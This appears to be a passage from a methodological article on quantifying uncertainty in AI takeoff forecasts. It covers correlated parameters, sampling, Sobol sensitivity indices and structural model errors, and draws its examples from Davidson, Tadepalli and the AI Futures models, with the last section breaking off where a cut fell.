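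The estimates come from unrelated data sources, so they are unlikely to share measurement errors, but the quantities themselves may be linked. Companies that expand their research faster should also improve efficiency faster. Such a link would narrow the range of the efficiency ratio, because its numerator and denominator would rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, the 95 percent interval would shrink from 0.45–2.52 to roughly 0.54–2.1.

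### Building links into a simulation

The most transparent method is to model the shared cause. If two parameters depend entirely on one unknown, the program can draw that unknown once and calculate both from it, as nuclear analysts do with failure rates. If they depend on it only partly, the program can calculate each parameter as the sum of a shared random component and a separate one. When the shared component accounts for 40 percent of each parameter's variance, the correlation between the parameters is 0.4.

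Sometimes a modeller can link parameters just by choosing different ones to draw. In Davidson's model, a modeller could draw the computing power needed for 20 percent automation and the gap between that and full automation, both in orders of magnitude, and add them to get the requirement for full automation. Draws with a small gap would then tend to have a small full requirement. If the range for 20 percent automation begins above what AI companies have already used, no draw can start takeoff in the past.

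Rank correlation is useful when the modeller expects a link between parameters but can't describe its cause. It measures how closely two sets of values follow the same order, so it works even if one parameter is log-normal and the other uniform. In 1982 the statisticians Iman and Conover published a way to impose it. In their method, the program draws each parameter separately, generates a second set of random numbers with the desired correlation, and then rearranges the parameter values so that their order matches that of the random numbers. Each parameter keeps the same distribution because only the pairing changes.

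A rank correlation does not determine how often two parameters are extreme together. To specify that, the modeller needs a copula, which is a rule for the joint distribution of the two parameters' percentiles. The most common is the Gaussian copula, for which the program draws two correlated normal numbers, converts each to a percentile and uses the parameter values at those percentiles.

The choice of copula matters most in the tails. If two parameters are independent and one is in its top 1 percent, the other has a 1 percent chance of being in its top 1 percent too. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, that chance is 13 percent. With a Student-t copula that has the same correlation and four degrees of freedom, it is about 29 percent. Forecasters can usually ignore this difference when estimating the median, but not when estimating the fastest 1 percent of takeoffs.

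To choose a correlation, the modeller can ask an expert how their median for one parameter would change if they learned that the other was at its 84th percentile, which is one standard deviation above the mean in a normal distribution. If the median would not move, the correlation is zero. If it would move up half a standard deviation, to what had been the 69th percentile, the correlation is about 0.5.

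No one can answer that question for every pair, because a model with eight parameters has 28 pairs and one with 33 has 528. The answers also have to be compatible. If A has a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, the correlation between B and C must be at least 0.62. It is easier to identify a few shared causes, such as the availability of computing power, and let them produce the correlations.

### Comparing independent and linked runs

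Before estimating a link precisely, a modeller should check whether it matters. This takes one simulation with independent parameters and another with a strong link between the pair in question. If the direction of the link is uncertain, a third simulation should reverse it.

In Forethought's model, for example, the initial speed-up and r could well be linked, because a shortage of computing power for experiments would lower both. But if AI starts by making all the easy improvements at once, a large initial speed-up might leave poorer returns afterwards. The table below uses Forethought's ranges for these two inputs and keeps the other two at their medians.

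| Link between initial speed-up and r | Three years of progress in one | Ten years of progress in one |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly opposed | 64% | 18% |
| None | 55% | 21% |
| Perfectly linked | 56% | 25% |

A perfect positive link between the two inputs barely changes the chance of three years of progress in one year, but it makes ten years of progress noticeably more likely, because that usually requires both inputs to be high. A perfect negative link raises the chance of three years because a high value of one input can compensate for a low value of the other. These are the most extreme links possible, and neither changes any probability by more than nine percentage points. Someone using this model can reasonably draw the two inputs independently and report the range of results across these links.

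If the result changes enough to affect a decision, the modeller should report both versions and explain which link seems more likely. The modeller should first test links between the parameters with the largest effects, since a link between two unimportant ones can change the result only slightly.

### Links created by fitting

Fitting a model to data can link parameters that started out independent. Suppose AI speeds up research through better coding and better choice of experiments, and the total speed-up is the product of these two factors. A forecaster thinks each factor is equally likely to be 1, 1.5 or 2, independently of the other. New evidence shows that the total is between 1.9 and 2.3. Only three of the nine combinations fit the evidence: 1 and 2, 1.5 and 1.5, and 2 and 1.

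Each factor is still equally likely to be 1, 1.5 or 2, but the two are now perfectly opposed, so the higher one is, the lower the other must be. Looking at each factor separately would not reveal this link. If the forecaster drew them independently again for the next simulation, two thirds of the draws would contradict the evidence.

Lifland and colleagues' November update did something similar on a much larger scale by discarding draws that did not match METR's estimate. The original parameter distributions do not describe how the parameters are linked in the remaining draws.

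Fitting parameters to data can also create positive links. Data on past software progress determine the ratio r = λ/β much better than either exponent alone, so a high λ must go with a high β. Suppose the data fix r at 1.4 but leave each exponent uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Drawing the exponents independently would spread r from 0.35 to 5.6, with many draws below 1.

After fitting, the modeller should keep each surviving draw as a complete set of values and reuse those sets in later simulations. Publishing the sets is better than publishing a table of ranges, because a reader can't reconstruct the links between parameters from the ranges.

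## Running the simulation and comparing it with the central run

Once the ranges and links are in place, the modeller can run the simulation. The work has five steps.

1. Draw the parameter values. Each draw needs a complete set, with the links between parameters built in. Saving every set, along with the seed of the random number generator, lets other people reproduce the draws.

2. Run the model on every set, and put the central values through the same version of the program. If the central run comes from an older version, part of its gap from the draws may be due to changes in the code.

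3. Store the whole trajectory of each run (software, computing power and automation at every time step), not just one final number.

4. Check that the quantiles have settled. A simple way is to split the draws into ten batches and compare the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles of each.

5. Find the central run's percentile among the draws, separately for each output that matters. A run can be near the median for the date of full automation and far from it for the length of takeoff.

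If one run takes a second, 10,000 runs take just under three hours on a single processor. The runs are independent, so several processors can share them.

Davidson's 2023 simulation shows why whole trajectories are worth storing. The same runs give several measures of takeoff. The median time from 20 to 100 percent automation is 2.9 years for cognitive tasks across the economy, but 4.3 years for tasks in research and development. The world economy takes a median of 2.4 years to go from growing at 5 percent a year to growing at 20 percent. A modeller who stored only one of these measures would have to rerun the simulation to get the others.

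The first step needs extra care in *GATE*, because its "uncertainty" setting covers only what the simulated investors do not know. Each run still has one true compute requirement for full automation, so users have to draw a new one for each run and leave the investors unsure of it. Suppose the investors consider 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 operations equally likely. Automation comes sooner than they expected if the true requirement is 10^30 and later if it is 10^36, and a single run shows only one of these cases.

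### How many draws a tail needs

The number of draws needed depends on how rare the outcome is. If an outcome has probability p, the number of draws that show it follows the binomial distribution. With N independent draws, the expected number is N × p, and the typical error in that number is:

standard deviation = √(N × p × (1 − p))

For an outcome with a true probability of 1 percent, the formula gives:

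| Draws | Expected number in the tail | Typical error in the estimated probability | Chance that no draw is in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 31% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10% | Practically zero |
| 40,000 | 400 | 5% | Practically zero |

About 300 draws give a 95 percent chance of seeing a 1 percent outcome at least once. Estimating its probability to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000, and halving that error takes four times as many. Epoch AI, which programmed Davidson's model and ran the simulations for it, used 10,000 draws, so a 1 percent tail contains about 100 runs.

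Estimating the middle of the distribution takes far fewer draws. With 1,000 draws, the share that falls below the true median is typically within 1.6 percentage points of 50 percent.

The same formula gives a margin of error for any quantile, without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. With 1,000 draws sorted by length, the estimated median lies between the 500th and 501st, and the true median lies between about the 469th and 532nd with 95 percent confidence. If the 469th and 532nd differ by a month, the estimate is precise enough for most purposes, but if they differ by three years, the modeller needs more draws. This margin covers only the error from using a limited number of draws, so adding more won't correct for a badly chosen parameter range.

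Discarding draws that conflict with new evidence can remove most of the sample. METR estimated that AI was speeding up progress by more than Lifland and colleagues had thought likely. Even the most aggressive of their earlier model-based forecasts put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 below 4 percent. If a filter keeps 4 percent of 10,000 draws, 400 remain, and a 1 percent tail of those is four runs. Getting 100 runs in that tail would take 250,000 draws.

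### Latin hypercube sampling

Random draws cover a range unevenly. If a modeller divides one parameter's distribution into ten equally likely slices and makes ten random draws, three or four of the slices will usually be empty. Latin hypercube sampling, which McKay, Beckman and Conover introduced in 1979, prevents this. For N draws, the program divides each parameter's distribution into N equally likely slices and takes one value from each slice. It then shuffles each parameter's values separately and combines them into N sets. Iman and Conover's method of rearranging values to create a rank correlation also works with Latin hypercube samples, because it changes only which values are combined.

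Drawing one value from each equal slice of a parameter's range can be much more accurate than random sampling when that parameter dominates. Suppose software grows for three years at a continuous rate that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 a year. The mean rise is 28.5-fold, and an estimate from 30 random draws is typically off by 4.2. Using one draw from each of 30 slices reduces the typical error to 0.2, which random sampling would need about 14,000 draws to match.

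Latin hypercube sampling helps much less with combinations of parameters, because the program still pairs their values at random. Suppose a very slow takeoff happens only when two independent parameters are both in their worst tenth, which has a probability of 1 percent. In 1,000 Latin hypercube draws, each parameter falls in its worst tenth exactly 100 times, but the number of draws in which both do varies. It averages 10, with a standard deviation of 2.8, compared with 3.1 for ordinary random draws. If the slow takeoff depended only on one parameter being in its worst 1 percent, exactly 10 draws would show it every time.

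Latin hypercube sampling makes the mean and median more stable with little extra computation, but forecasters who care about rare combinations of parameter values still need thousands of draws. It also makes the sampling error harder to calculate, because the binomial formula assumes independent draws. Forecasters can estimate the error by running ten separate hypercubes of 1,000 draws each and measuring how much the results differ.

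### Runs that never reach the milestone

In Davidson's simulation, 89 percent of draws reach full automation before 2100, when the simulation ends. The other 11 percent have no date, but full automation takes until at least 2100 in all of them, so the program can still calculate quantiles by placing these draws last when it orders the results by date. The median date of full automation is 2043, the 80th percentile is 2070, and the 90th is "2100 or later".

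Leaving out the unfinished runs would move the forecast's 90th percentile from "2100 or later" to about 2070, because the 90th percentile of the finished runs is the 80th percentile of all runs. The median would move only from 2043 to about 2041. The omission would therefore badly mislead someone planning for a late arrival, though a reader who saw only the median would hardly notice it.

Calculating a mean requires an exact date for every run, so the modeller has to decide how to treat the unfinished ones. The mean date of full automation in Davidson's simulation is 2051.5. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives a mean of about 2046 for the finished runs alone and about 2052 if every unfinished run counts as finishing in 2100. The published mean therefore appears to use 2100 for the unfinished runs, which would make it a lower bound. If those runs would finish in 2150 on average,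 the mean would be about 2057.

Takeoff length is more complicated because a run can be unfinished in two ways. If AI has reached 20 percent automation but not 100 percent by 2100, we know only the minimum length of takeoff. If it hasn't reached 20 percent, takeoff hasn't begun and has no length yet. Davidson excludes both kinds of run, so a mean takeoff length from this simulation covers only finished runs and needs a label such as "mean among the 89 percent of draws that finish by 2100".

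This exclusion favours short takeoffs. A takeoff that begins in 2090 counts only if it lasts less than ten years, while one that begins in 2030 can last almost 70. The mean duration among finished runs is 5.1 years. If another 3 percent of draws began takeoff before 2100 but took 40 years to complete it, including them would raise the mean to 6.2 years.

Runs can also crash. In a takeoff model, the runs that crash are often the fastest, because the value for software grows too large for the computer to store. If the program silently drops them, the remaining draws are biased towards slow takeoffs. The modeller should record why each run stopped. A run that crashed after passing the milestone still has a valid date and should be counted with the finished runs.

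### The results of Davidson's 2023 simulation

The published figures for the time between 20 and 100 percent automation of cognitive tasks, among runs that finished, are:

| Measure | Years |
|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 0.3 |
| 10th percentile | 0.8 |
| 20th percentile | 1.2 |
| Median | 2.9 |
| Mean | 5.1 |
| 80th percentile | 7.6 |
| 90th percentile | 12.5 |
| 99th percentile | 28.0 |

About two thirds of these runs are shorter than the mean of 5.1 years. The slowest tenth pull the mean up, contributing at least 1.4 of those years. The distribution is much more symmetric in ratio terms, with the 90th percentile 4.3 times the median and the median 3.6 times the 10th percentile.

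A three-year central run would be close to the median but two years below the mean, while a five-year run would be close to the mean but longer than about two thirds of the finished draws. Neither would show that a tenth of finished takeoffs last less than ten months, or that another tenth last more than twelve years.

Subtracting one median date from another doesn't give the median length either. The median dates for 20 percent and full automation are 2038.3 and 2043.3, five years apart, but the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years. Part of this discrepancy arises because the dates include unfinished runs and the lengths don't. But the two results can differ even when every run finishes. Suppose three takeoffs run from 2028 to 2029, from 2030 to 2038 and from 2040 to 2041. The median start is 2030 and the median end is 2038, eight years apart, but the median takeoff lasts one year. The program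 therefore has to subtract the dates within each run before finding the median, which is another reason to store whole trajectories.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the same website, gives a different median takeoff of 3.6 years. The treatment of unfinished runs doesn't explain the difference, because this figure also covers only runs that reach full automation before 2100. Chance doesn't explain it either, because with about 8,900 finished runs the median should typically be within about 0.04 years of its true value, and the gap is 0.7 years. The median date of full automation also differs, at 2045 instead of 2043. Epoch AI was still developing the model when it announced the website, so the two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the program or its inputs. A version number and date next to each result would have shown whether they do.

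Epoch AI published a second simulation that differs only in using a more aggressive distribution for the computing power that full automation needs. This is a good way to handle a disputed input, because readers who disagree with Davidson about it can see results closer to their own view without running the model.

These dates are now mainly of historical interest, and the median of 2043, estimated in 2023, should not be used as a current forecast. A few percent of the draws had full automation arriving before December 2026, and events have ruled those out. More importantly, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from METR's November findings that AI is already speeding up AI research more, and improving faster, than he had realised. He calls this a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, and a more moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating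 afterwards. The simulation is still a good example of how far the mean and median of one model can diverge.

### Comparisons in newer models

Forethought's central run made 4.4 years of progress in its first year. Of the draws, 57 percent made at least three years of progress in one year and 18 percent made at least ten, so the central run falls between the 43rd and 82nd percentiles. Interpolation suggests it is a little under the 60th. As an estimate of the median, it is slightly too fast but quite usable.

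The AI Futures Project now publishes both kinds of result side by side. A table in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* has separate columns for the most likely year, the median arrival date and the arrival date with median parameters, which comes from the central run. The forecasters say that this last date sometimes differs significantly from the median of the simulations. They added the table partly because some press reports had compared one kind of figure with another.

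The column for median parameters does not apply to the forecasters' overall predictions. Those include adjustments for things the model leaves out, so no single set of parameters would produce them. Comparing the central run with the model's own median shows what propagation changed, whereas a forecaster's overall median also reflects those adjustments.

The simple extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues gave July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a gap of only two months. The model extends recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line and assumes that automation will not speed up that growth further.

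Several features of such a model tend to keep the gap small. The wait is the remaining distance divided by the rate of progress, so the central run stays near the median if each is roughly as likely to be double its best guess as half, and similarly for other ratios, as in the Automated Coder formula. The model also has no feedback loop, so no threshold separates runs that accelerate from runs that fizzle. The milestone is near, which leaves little time for differences in the rate to add up. Suppose the central wait is ten months and the rate is equally likely to be two thirds of the best guess, equal to it or one and a half times as high. The waits are then 15, 10 and 6.7 months, and their mean is about two weeks longer than the central wait. If the central wait were ten years, the same uncertainty would make the mean almost seven months longer.

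When Lifland and colleagues published, July 2027 was about eight months away and September about ten, so their treatment of parameter uncertainty changes the remaining wait by two months, which is a fifth or a quarter of it. That could matter to a company deciding how quickly to finish its security work. But the choice of model matters more, because the other simple models in the same update give dates as late as mid-2028.

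## Finding which parameters drive the spread

A simulation shows how widely outcomes vary, but not which input parameters cause the variation. Sensitivity analysis traces the spread back to particular inputs. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) describes two common uses for it: finding the inputs most worth measuring better, and finding those that matter so little that the modeller can fix them at one value.

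### Changing one parameter at a time

The most familiar method varies one parameter at a time around the central run. The earlier checks used it to see how the outcome curves as a parameter changes, and it works well for that. For ranking parameters, it has the same fault as the central run, because every run keeps all the other parameters at their best guesses. It can't detect interactions, where two parameters' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

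Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, used geometry to argue against varying one parameter at a time. If a model has three parameters, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their combinations fill a cube with the central run in the middle. Moving one parameter at a time from there can reach the centre of each face but never a corner. All of these runs lie inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube, which takes up 52 percent of its volume. That share falls to 31 percent with four parameters, as in Forethought's model, 1.6 percent with eight, as in METR's, and 0.25 percent with ten. Even these figures overstate the coverage, because the runs lie on a few straight lines inside the sphere.

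Volume alone can't show how well a search covers the parameter space, because any finite set of runs has zero volume. Where the runs fall matters more. With ten independent parameters, 62 percent of random draws have at least two parameters in the top or bottom tenth of their ranges, but a one-at-a-time search never tests such combinations.

None of this matters in a linear model, where each parameter has the same effect whatever the values of the others. But few models are linear. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* reviewed 280 highly cited papers and classed 61 percent of the models as nonlinear and only 7 percent as linear, with the rest unclear. Even so, 42 percent of the sensitivity analyses changed one input at a time. This method is attractive partly because any change in the outcome must come from the input that was changed. Saltelli and colleagues also suspect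 that modelers avoid varying all the inputs together because the range of results may be inconveniently wide.

### Sobol indices

The standard alternative varies all the parameters together and divides up the variance of the outcome. It uses two numbers for each parameter, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. With Y for the outcome and X for one parameter:

first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

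total index = E[Var(Y | all parameters except X)] / Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the mean outcome among draws with a given value of X. The first-order index is the share of the outcome's variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned only X. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the forecaster learned every other parameter. When the parameters are independent, the total index is at least as large as the first-order index, and the difference comes from interactions between X and the other parameters.

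Suppose takeoff normally lasts two years. A chip shortage and a data shortage each have an independent 10 percent chance of happening. Companies can work around either shortage alone, but if both happen, takeoff lasts 12 years. The chance of that is 1 percent, so the variance of takeoff length is 0.99.

If the forecaster learns that there will be no chip shortage, takeoff is certain to last two years and the variance drops to zero. If the forecaster learns that there will be a shortage, takeoff has a 10 percent chance of lasting 12 years and the variance rises to 9. The average remaining variance is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so learning about chips removes 0.09 of the original 0.99. This gives chips a first-order index of 9 percent, and data has the same index by symmetry. Their interaction accounts for the other 82 percent, so each has a total index of 91 percent. A one-at-a-time search from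 the central run, which has no shortages, would show no effect from either.

Before fixing a parameter at one value, a modeller should check that its total index is small, not just its first-order index.

To estimate both indices, the program makes two independent sets of draws, A and B. For each parameter, it then builds another set that takes that parameter's values from A and all the others from B. The new runs share only that parameter with A, so the correlation between their outcomes and A's is the first-order index. They share every other parameter with B, so the total index is one minus the correlation between their outcomes and B's. With eight parameters and 10,000 draws in each set, this takes 100,000 runs.

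The modeller can also estimate first-order indices from existing draws. The modeller sorts the draws by one parameter, cuts them into, say, 20 equal slices and calculates the mean outcome in each. The variance of those 20 means, divided by the variance of all the outcomes, is approximately that parameter's first-order index.

### Infinite variance and linked inputs

Sobol indices are meaningless if the variance is infinite, as it is for the waiting times in the earlier example, where ε could be close to zero. The program will still print a number. One remedy is to use a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the wait exceeds ten years. An outcome coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no has a variance of at most 0.25.

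In that example, ε was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and the wait was 1/(ε × g). Suppose the initial growth rate g is also uncertain, with a log-uniform distribution from 0.5 to 2 per year.

| Question | Share of draws with a yes | Index of ε | Index of g | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the wait longer than 2 years? | 79% | 30% | 26% | 43% |
| Is the wait longer than 10 years? | 18% | 73% | 3% | 24% |

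The two parameters matter about equally for the shorter wait, but ε matters far more for the longer one. A ranking of the parameters therefore applies only to the question the modeller asked.

Changes in quantiles are another option. The median wait is 18 years among draws in the lowest fifth of ε and 1.9 years among those in the highest. For g, the medians are 5.8 and 1.9 years. These comparisons don't require a finite variance and are easy to explain.

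When parameters are correlated, their first-order and total indices no longer divide the variance between them. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two equally uncertain, normally distributed parameters. If they are independent, both indices are 50 percent for each parameter. If their correlation is 0.8, each parameter's first-order index rises to 90 percent, because learning one reveals most of the other. Each total index falls to 10 percent, because little uncertainty remains about either parameter once the other is known. The first-order index still gives the benefit of measuring a parameter.

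The method with sets A and B also breaks the links between parameters, because it combines values from different draws. Slicing the original draws preserves those links. Another solution is to treat linked parameters as a group and calculate one index for it. Other indices measure how far the entire distribution of outcomes shifts when an input becomes known. *gsaot* (2025), a software package for calculating these indices, demonstrates them on the climate equations of Nordhaus's DICE model, where five of the 16 inputs depend on one another. The demonstration needed only 2,000 runs.

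### Tadepalli's analysis of efficiency and capability

Tadepalli used Sobol indices to find which data would do most to settle whether a software intelligence explosion could happen. The model produces an explosion only if two ratios both exceed 1, one for efficiency and one for capability (the share of AI research tasks that AI can do). Neither can make up for the other, because if only efficiency improves, research is limited by how fast people finish the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks.

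Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli combines the growth of the time horizon with data on how long tasks take to calculate how fast the human share of the work shrinks. At the central values, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

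The model has six uncertain inputs. The growth rates in the table are continuous, so 0.92 a year means a 2.5-fold rise.

| Input | Central value | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 0.92 a year | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth in research labour | 0.86 a year | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Tail index of task lengths (higher means fewer very long tasks) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
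| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Growth in time horizon | 1.93 a year | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |

Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 percent of Tadepalli's 200,000 draws. Only the capability ratio exceeded 1 in 37 percent, only the efficiency ratio in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli cautions against reading the 49 percent, which is a share of draws, as the probability of an explosion.

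The indices in the table are for the yes-or-no outcome of whether a draw has an explosion. Efficiency growth clearly matters most. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth has an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Learning the other five inputs together would remove only 24 percent of the variance, so the total index for efficiency growth is 76 percent. The six first-order indices add up to 61 percent, and the remaining 39 percent of the variance comes from interactions between inputs.

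A one-at-a-time search would also have picked out the top two inputs, since either can push the efficiency ratio below 1 on its own. But it would have missed every capability shortfall, and these occur in about one draw in seven. With the other inputs at their central values, lowering either the tail index or the elasticity to its minimum leaves the capability ratio at about 1.4, but lowering both reduces it to 0.54.

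The ranking also depends on the range assumed for each parameter. Efficiency growth can vary almost fivefold and growth in research labour less than twofold, which is partly why their indices differ so much. The range for efficiency growth is debatable. Tadepalli combined four estimates, of 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 a year, into one log-normal distribution that gives the lowest practically no chance of being right. Drawing one of the four at random each time, with Tadepalli's weights and margins of error, would put the efficiency ratio above 1 in about 57 percent of draws, so the choice of distribution makes little difference to that result. When analysts can't agree on a distribution, they can repeat the sensitivity analysis with each candidate and see whether the ranking holds. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) examines this problem using DICE.

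### The ranking published with Davidson's model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, ranked parameters by the one-at-a-time method. The analysis moved each parameter from a conservative value, meaning one that slows takeoff, to an aggressive one, with the others held fixed. Davidson concluded that these mattered most for the speed of takeoff, in order:

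1. the computing power needed for full automation with 2020 algorithms
2. the gap in effective compute between 20 percent and full automation
3. the loss from doing more research in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how much the tasks AI can't yet do hold back research
7. how far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer

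Epoch AI calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis". It is a reasonable first look at a large model, but its starting point is not typical of the draws. Takeoff lasts about five years at Davidson's best-guess values, compared with a median of about three in the simulation. Davidson gives two reasons for the difference. The simulation rejects draws in which AI could already do too much, which lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. It also allows that AI research may be easier to automate than other work.

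The order of the top two parameters is especially doubtful because they are linked, as described earlier. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post about the same research, Davidson calls the gap "probably the biggest determinant" of takeoff speed, although it comes second in the ranking. Both can be right if much of the computing requirement's effect comes through the gap. Treating the two parameters as a group would avoid dividing their effect between them.

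The ranking also applies only to the length of takeoff. Davidson found that, with the difficulty of full automation unchanged, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays full automation by three years. The same value can therefore be aggressive for forecasting the length of takeoff but conservative for forecasting the date of full automation. Applying the slicing method to the simulation's 10,000 draws could produce a separate first-order ranking for each outcome without new runs.

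### Deciding what to measure next

Tadepalli concludes that better data on efficiency growth in the most advanced AI systems would do the most to show whether an explosion is plausible. The highest of the four existing estimates is 13 times the lowest. The one closest to measuring the right quantity relies on the prices of a small set of openly available models over about a year and a half.

Measuring a parameter with a large sensitivity index would reduce uncertainty, but this helps a decision-maker only if the result could change a decision. The value of information measures this benefit as the expected loss from the best decision available now minus the expected loss from deciding after seeing the new evidence.

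Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI progress will accelerate. If progress does accelerate, the company will lose $100 million unless it has already spent $30 million on security. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $50 million, so the company should spend the $30 million.

Suppose a study could establish whether efficiency growth is fast or slow, and the two are equally likely. The chance of acceleration is 85 percent if growth is fast and 15 percent if it is slow. With fast growth, the company would still spend $30 million. With slow growth, it would do nothing and accept an expected loss of $15 million. The average cost would be $22.5 million instead of $30 million, so the study is worth $7.5 million.

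A study of another parameter might move the chance of acceleration to either 40 or 60 percent. The company would pay for security in both cases, so the study is worth nothing to it, even though the parameter has a first-order index of 4 percent. A parameter with a large index may not be worth studying either. Efficiency growth has an index of 49 percent in this example, but if security cost only $10 million, the company would buy security whatever a study of efficiency growth found.

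Real studies are also sometimes wrong. If the efficiency study is right only 80 percent of the time, a finding of slow growth lowers the chance of acceleration to 29 percent instead of 15. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of $29 million, barely less than the cost of security, and the value of the study falls from $7.5 million to $0.5 million. The value of a perfect measurement is therefore an upper limit on the value of a real study, and the company can reject any study that costs more than that without estimating its accuracy.

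## Allowing for errors in the model itself

Modellers call doubt about a model's equations structural uncertainty. Measuring a parameter better narrows its range but can't correct a wrong equation. Increasing the number of parameter draws from 10,000 to 100,000 can't correct it either, because the extra draws only give a smoother distribution around the wrong answer.

Nuclear regulators tell analysts to treat it separately. The guidance by Drouin and colleagues, which the NRC calls NUREG-1855, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty:

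- Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values in a model, such as a valve's failure rate. Analysts propagate it by simulation.
- Model uncertainty arises where experts disagree about how to represent something, such as the way a coolant pump's seals behave once cooling fails. Analysts rerun the model with each credible alternative and check whether the decision changes.
- Completeness uncertainty is doubt about what the model leaves out. Analysts can put an upper limit on the effect of a known omission. No calculation covers omissions that nobody has thought of, so engineers rely on safety margins and independent layers of protection.

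Takeoff models have all three problems. The value of r is an uncertain parameter. Estimates of how far researchers can substitute for computing power depend partly on the choice of equations, as Whitfill and Wu's two versions showed. The AI Futures Model leaves out automated hardware research, an omission its builders know about and adjust for by hand.

### A curve that reaches infinity

*AI 2027* came with a model of when AI would become a superhuman coder. In 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the model's equations and code.

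One of the model's two methods extended METR's time horizon, here the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. The forecasters gave about 40 percent probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. They gave about the same to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time needed for n doublings on that curve is:

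time = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total. The table starts both curves at 15 minutes, as the model did, and leaves out any effect of AI on research.

| Months from start | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
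| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The two horizons differ by about 20 percent after a year, which is too little to detect with noisy measurements, but by a factor of more than 150 after three years.

titotal's most telling point was that the date of infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 percent shrinkage. AI could start with a horizon of a nanosecond, and a superhuman coder could require a trillion years, and the curve would still get there within 45 months. One reader tried a milder version of this on the full simulation, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date moved only to 2035.

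Propagating the uncertainty did not reveal the problem because the simulation drew the first doubling time at random, with an 80 percent interval of 2.5 to 9 months, but kept the shrinkage at exactly 10 percent. On this curve, every draw reached infinity after ten times its first doubling time, which is 25 months at the low end of the interval and 90 months at the high end. A shrinkage of 5 percent would have doubled these times.

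titotal called the 10 percent arbitrary and found the arguments for the curve weak. One of them was that companies had begun releasing AI systems sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that shorter delays make progress between public releases look faster than it was inside the companies, so this consideration counts against the curve.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, withdrew that argument, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and let the shrinkage vary in a newer version. But Lifland defended the general shape, arguing that if AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some point, and that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one day to ten. Lifland conceded that the choice of function was "fairly arbitrary" but thought titotal's alternative less plausible. Lifland also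 argued that a model restricted to factors with good data would omit some of the most important ones, and called this model the "least bad" available.

Lifland's reasoning supports an infinite horizon eventually. But the forecast depended on when that would happen, and the reasoning gives no grounds for expecting it after 45 months instead of 20 years.

### How the correction moved the forecast

When the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, it compared central runs of the old and new versions. With superexponential growth, the old model's median parameters gave a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model's gave December 2031. The modellers broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

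| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Revised parameter estimates | 1 year |

The two-year item had two causes. The old model left out diminishing returns in this part of the calculation, so if AI doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for ever. The modellers had not noticed this assumption. Partly because of a programming error, the old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the years before the superhuman coder.

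Roughly three of the five years therefore came from changes to the equations and code, which no parameter range in the old model allowed for. The new distribution gave a 9 percent chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date. A forecaster who had trusted both models equally would have put that chance at about 30 percent, the average of the old model's 50 percent and the new model's 9 percent.

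Correcting known mistakes did not make the new forecast reliable. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. New measurements and revised parameters explained that change, but the next surprise was harder to explain within the model.

### The November 2026 test

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first close look by outsiders at how much AI was speeding up research at a leading company. Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed internal performance data, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

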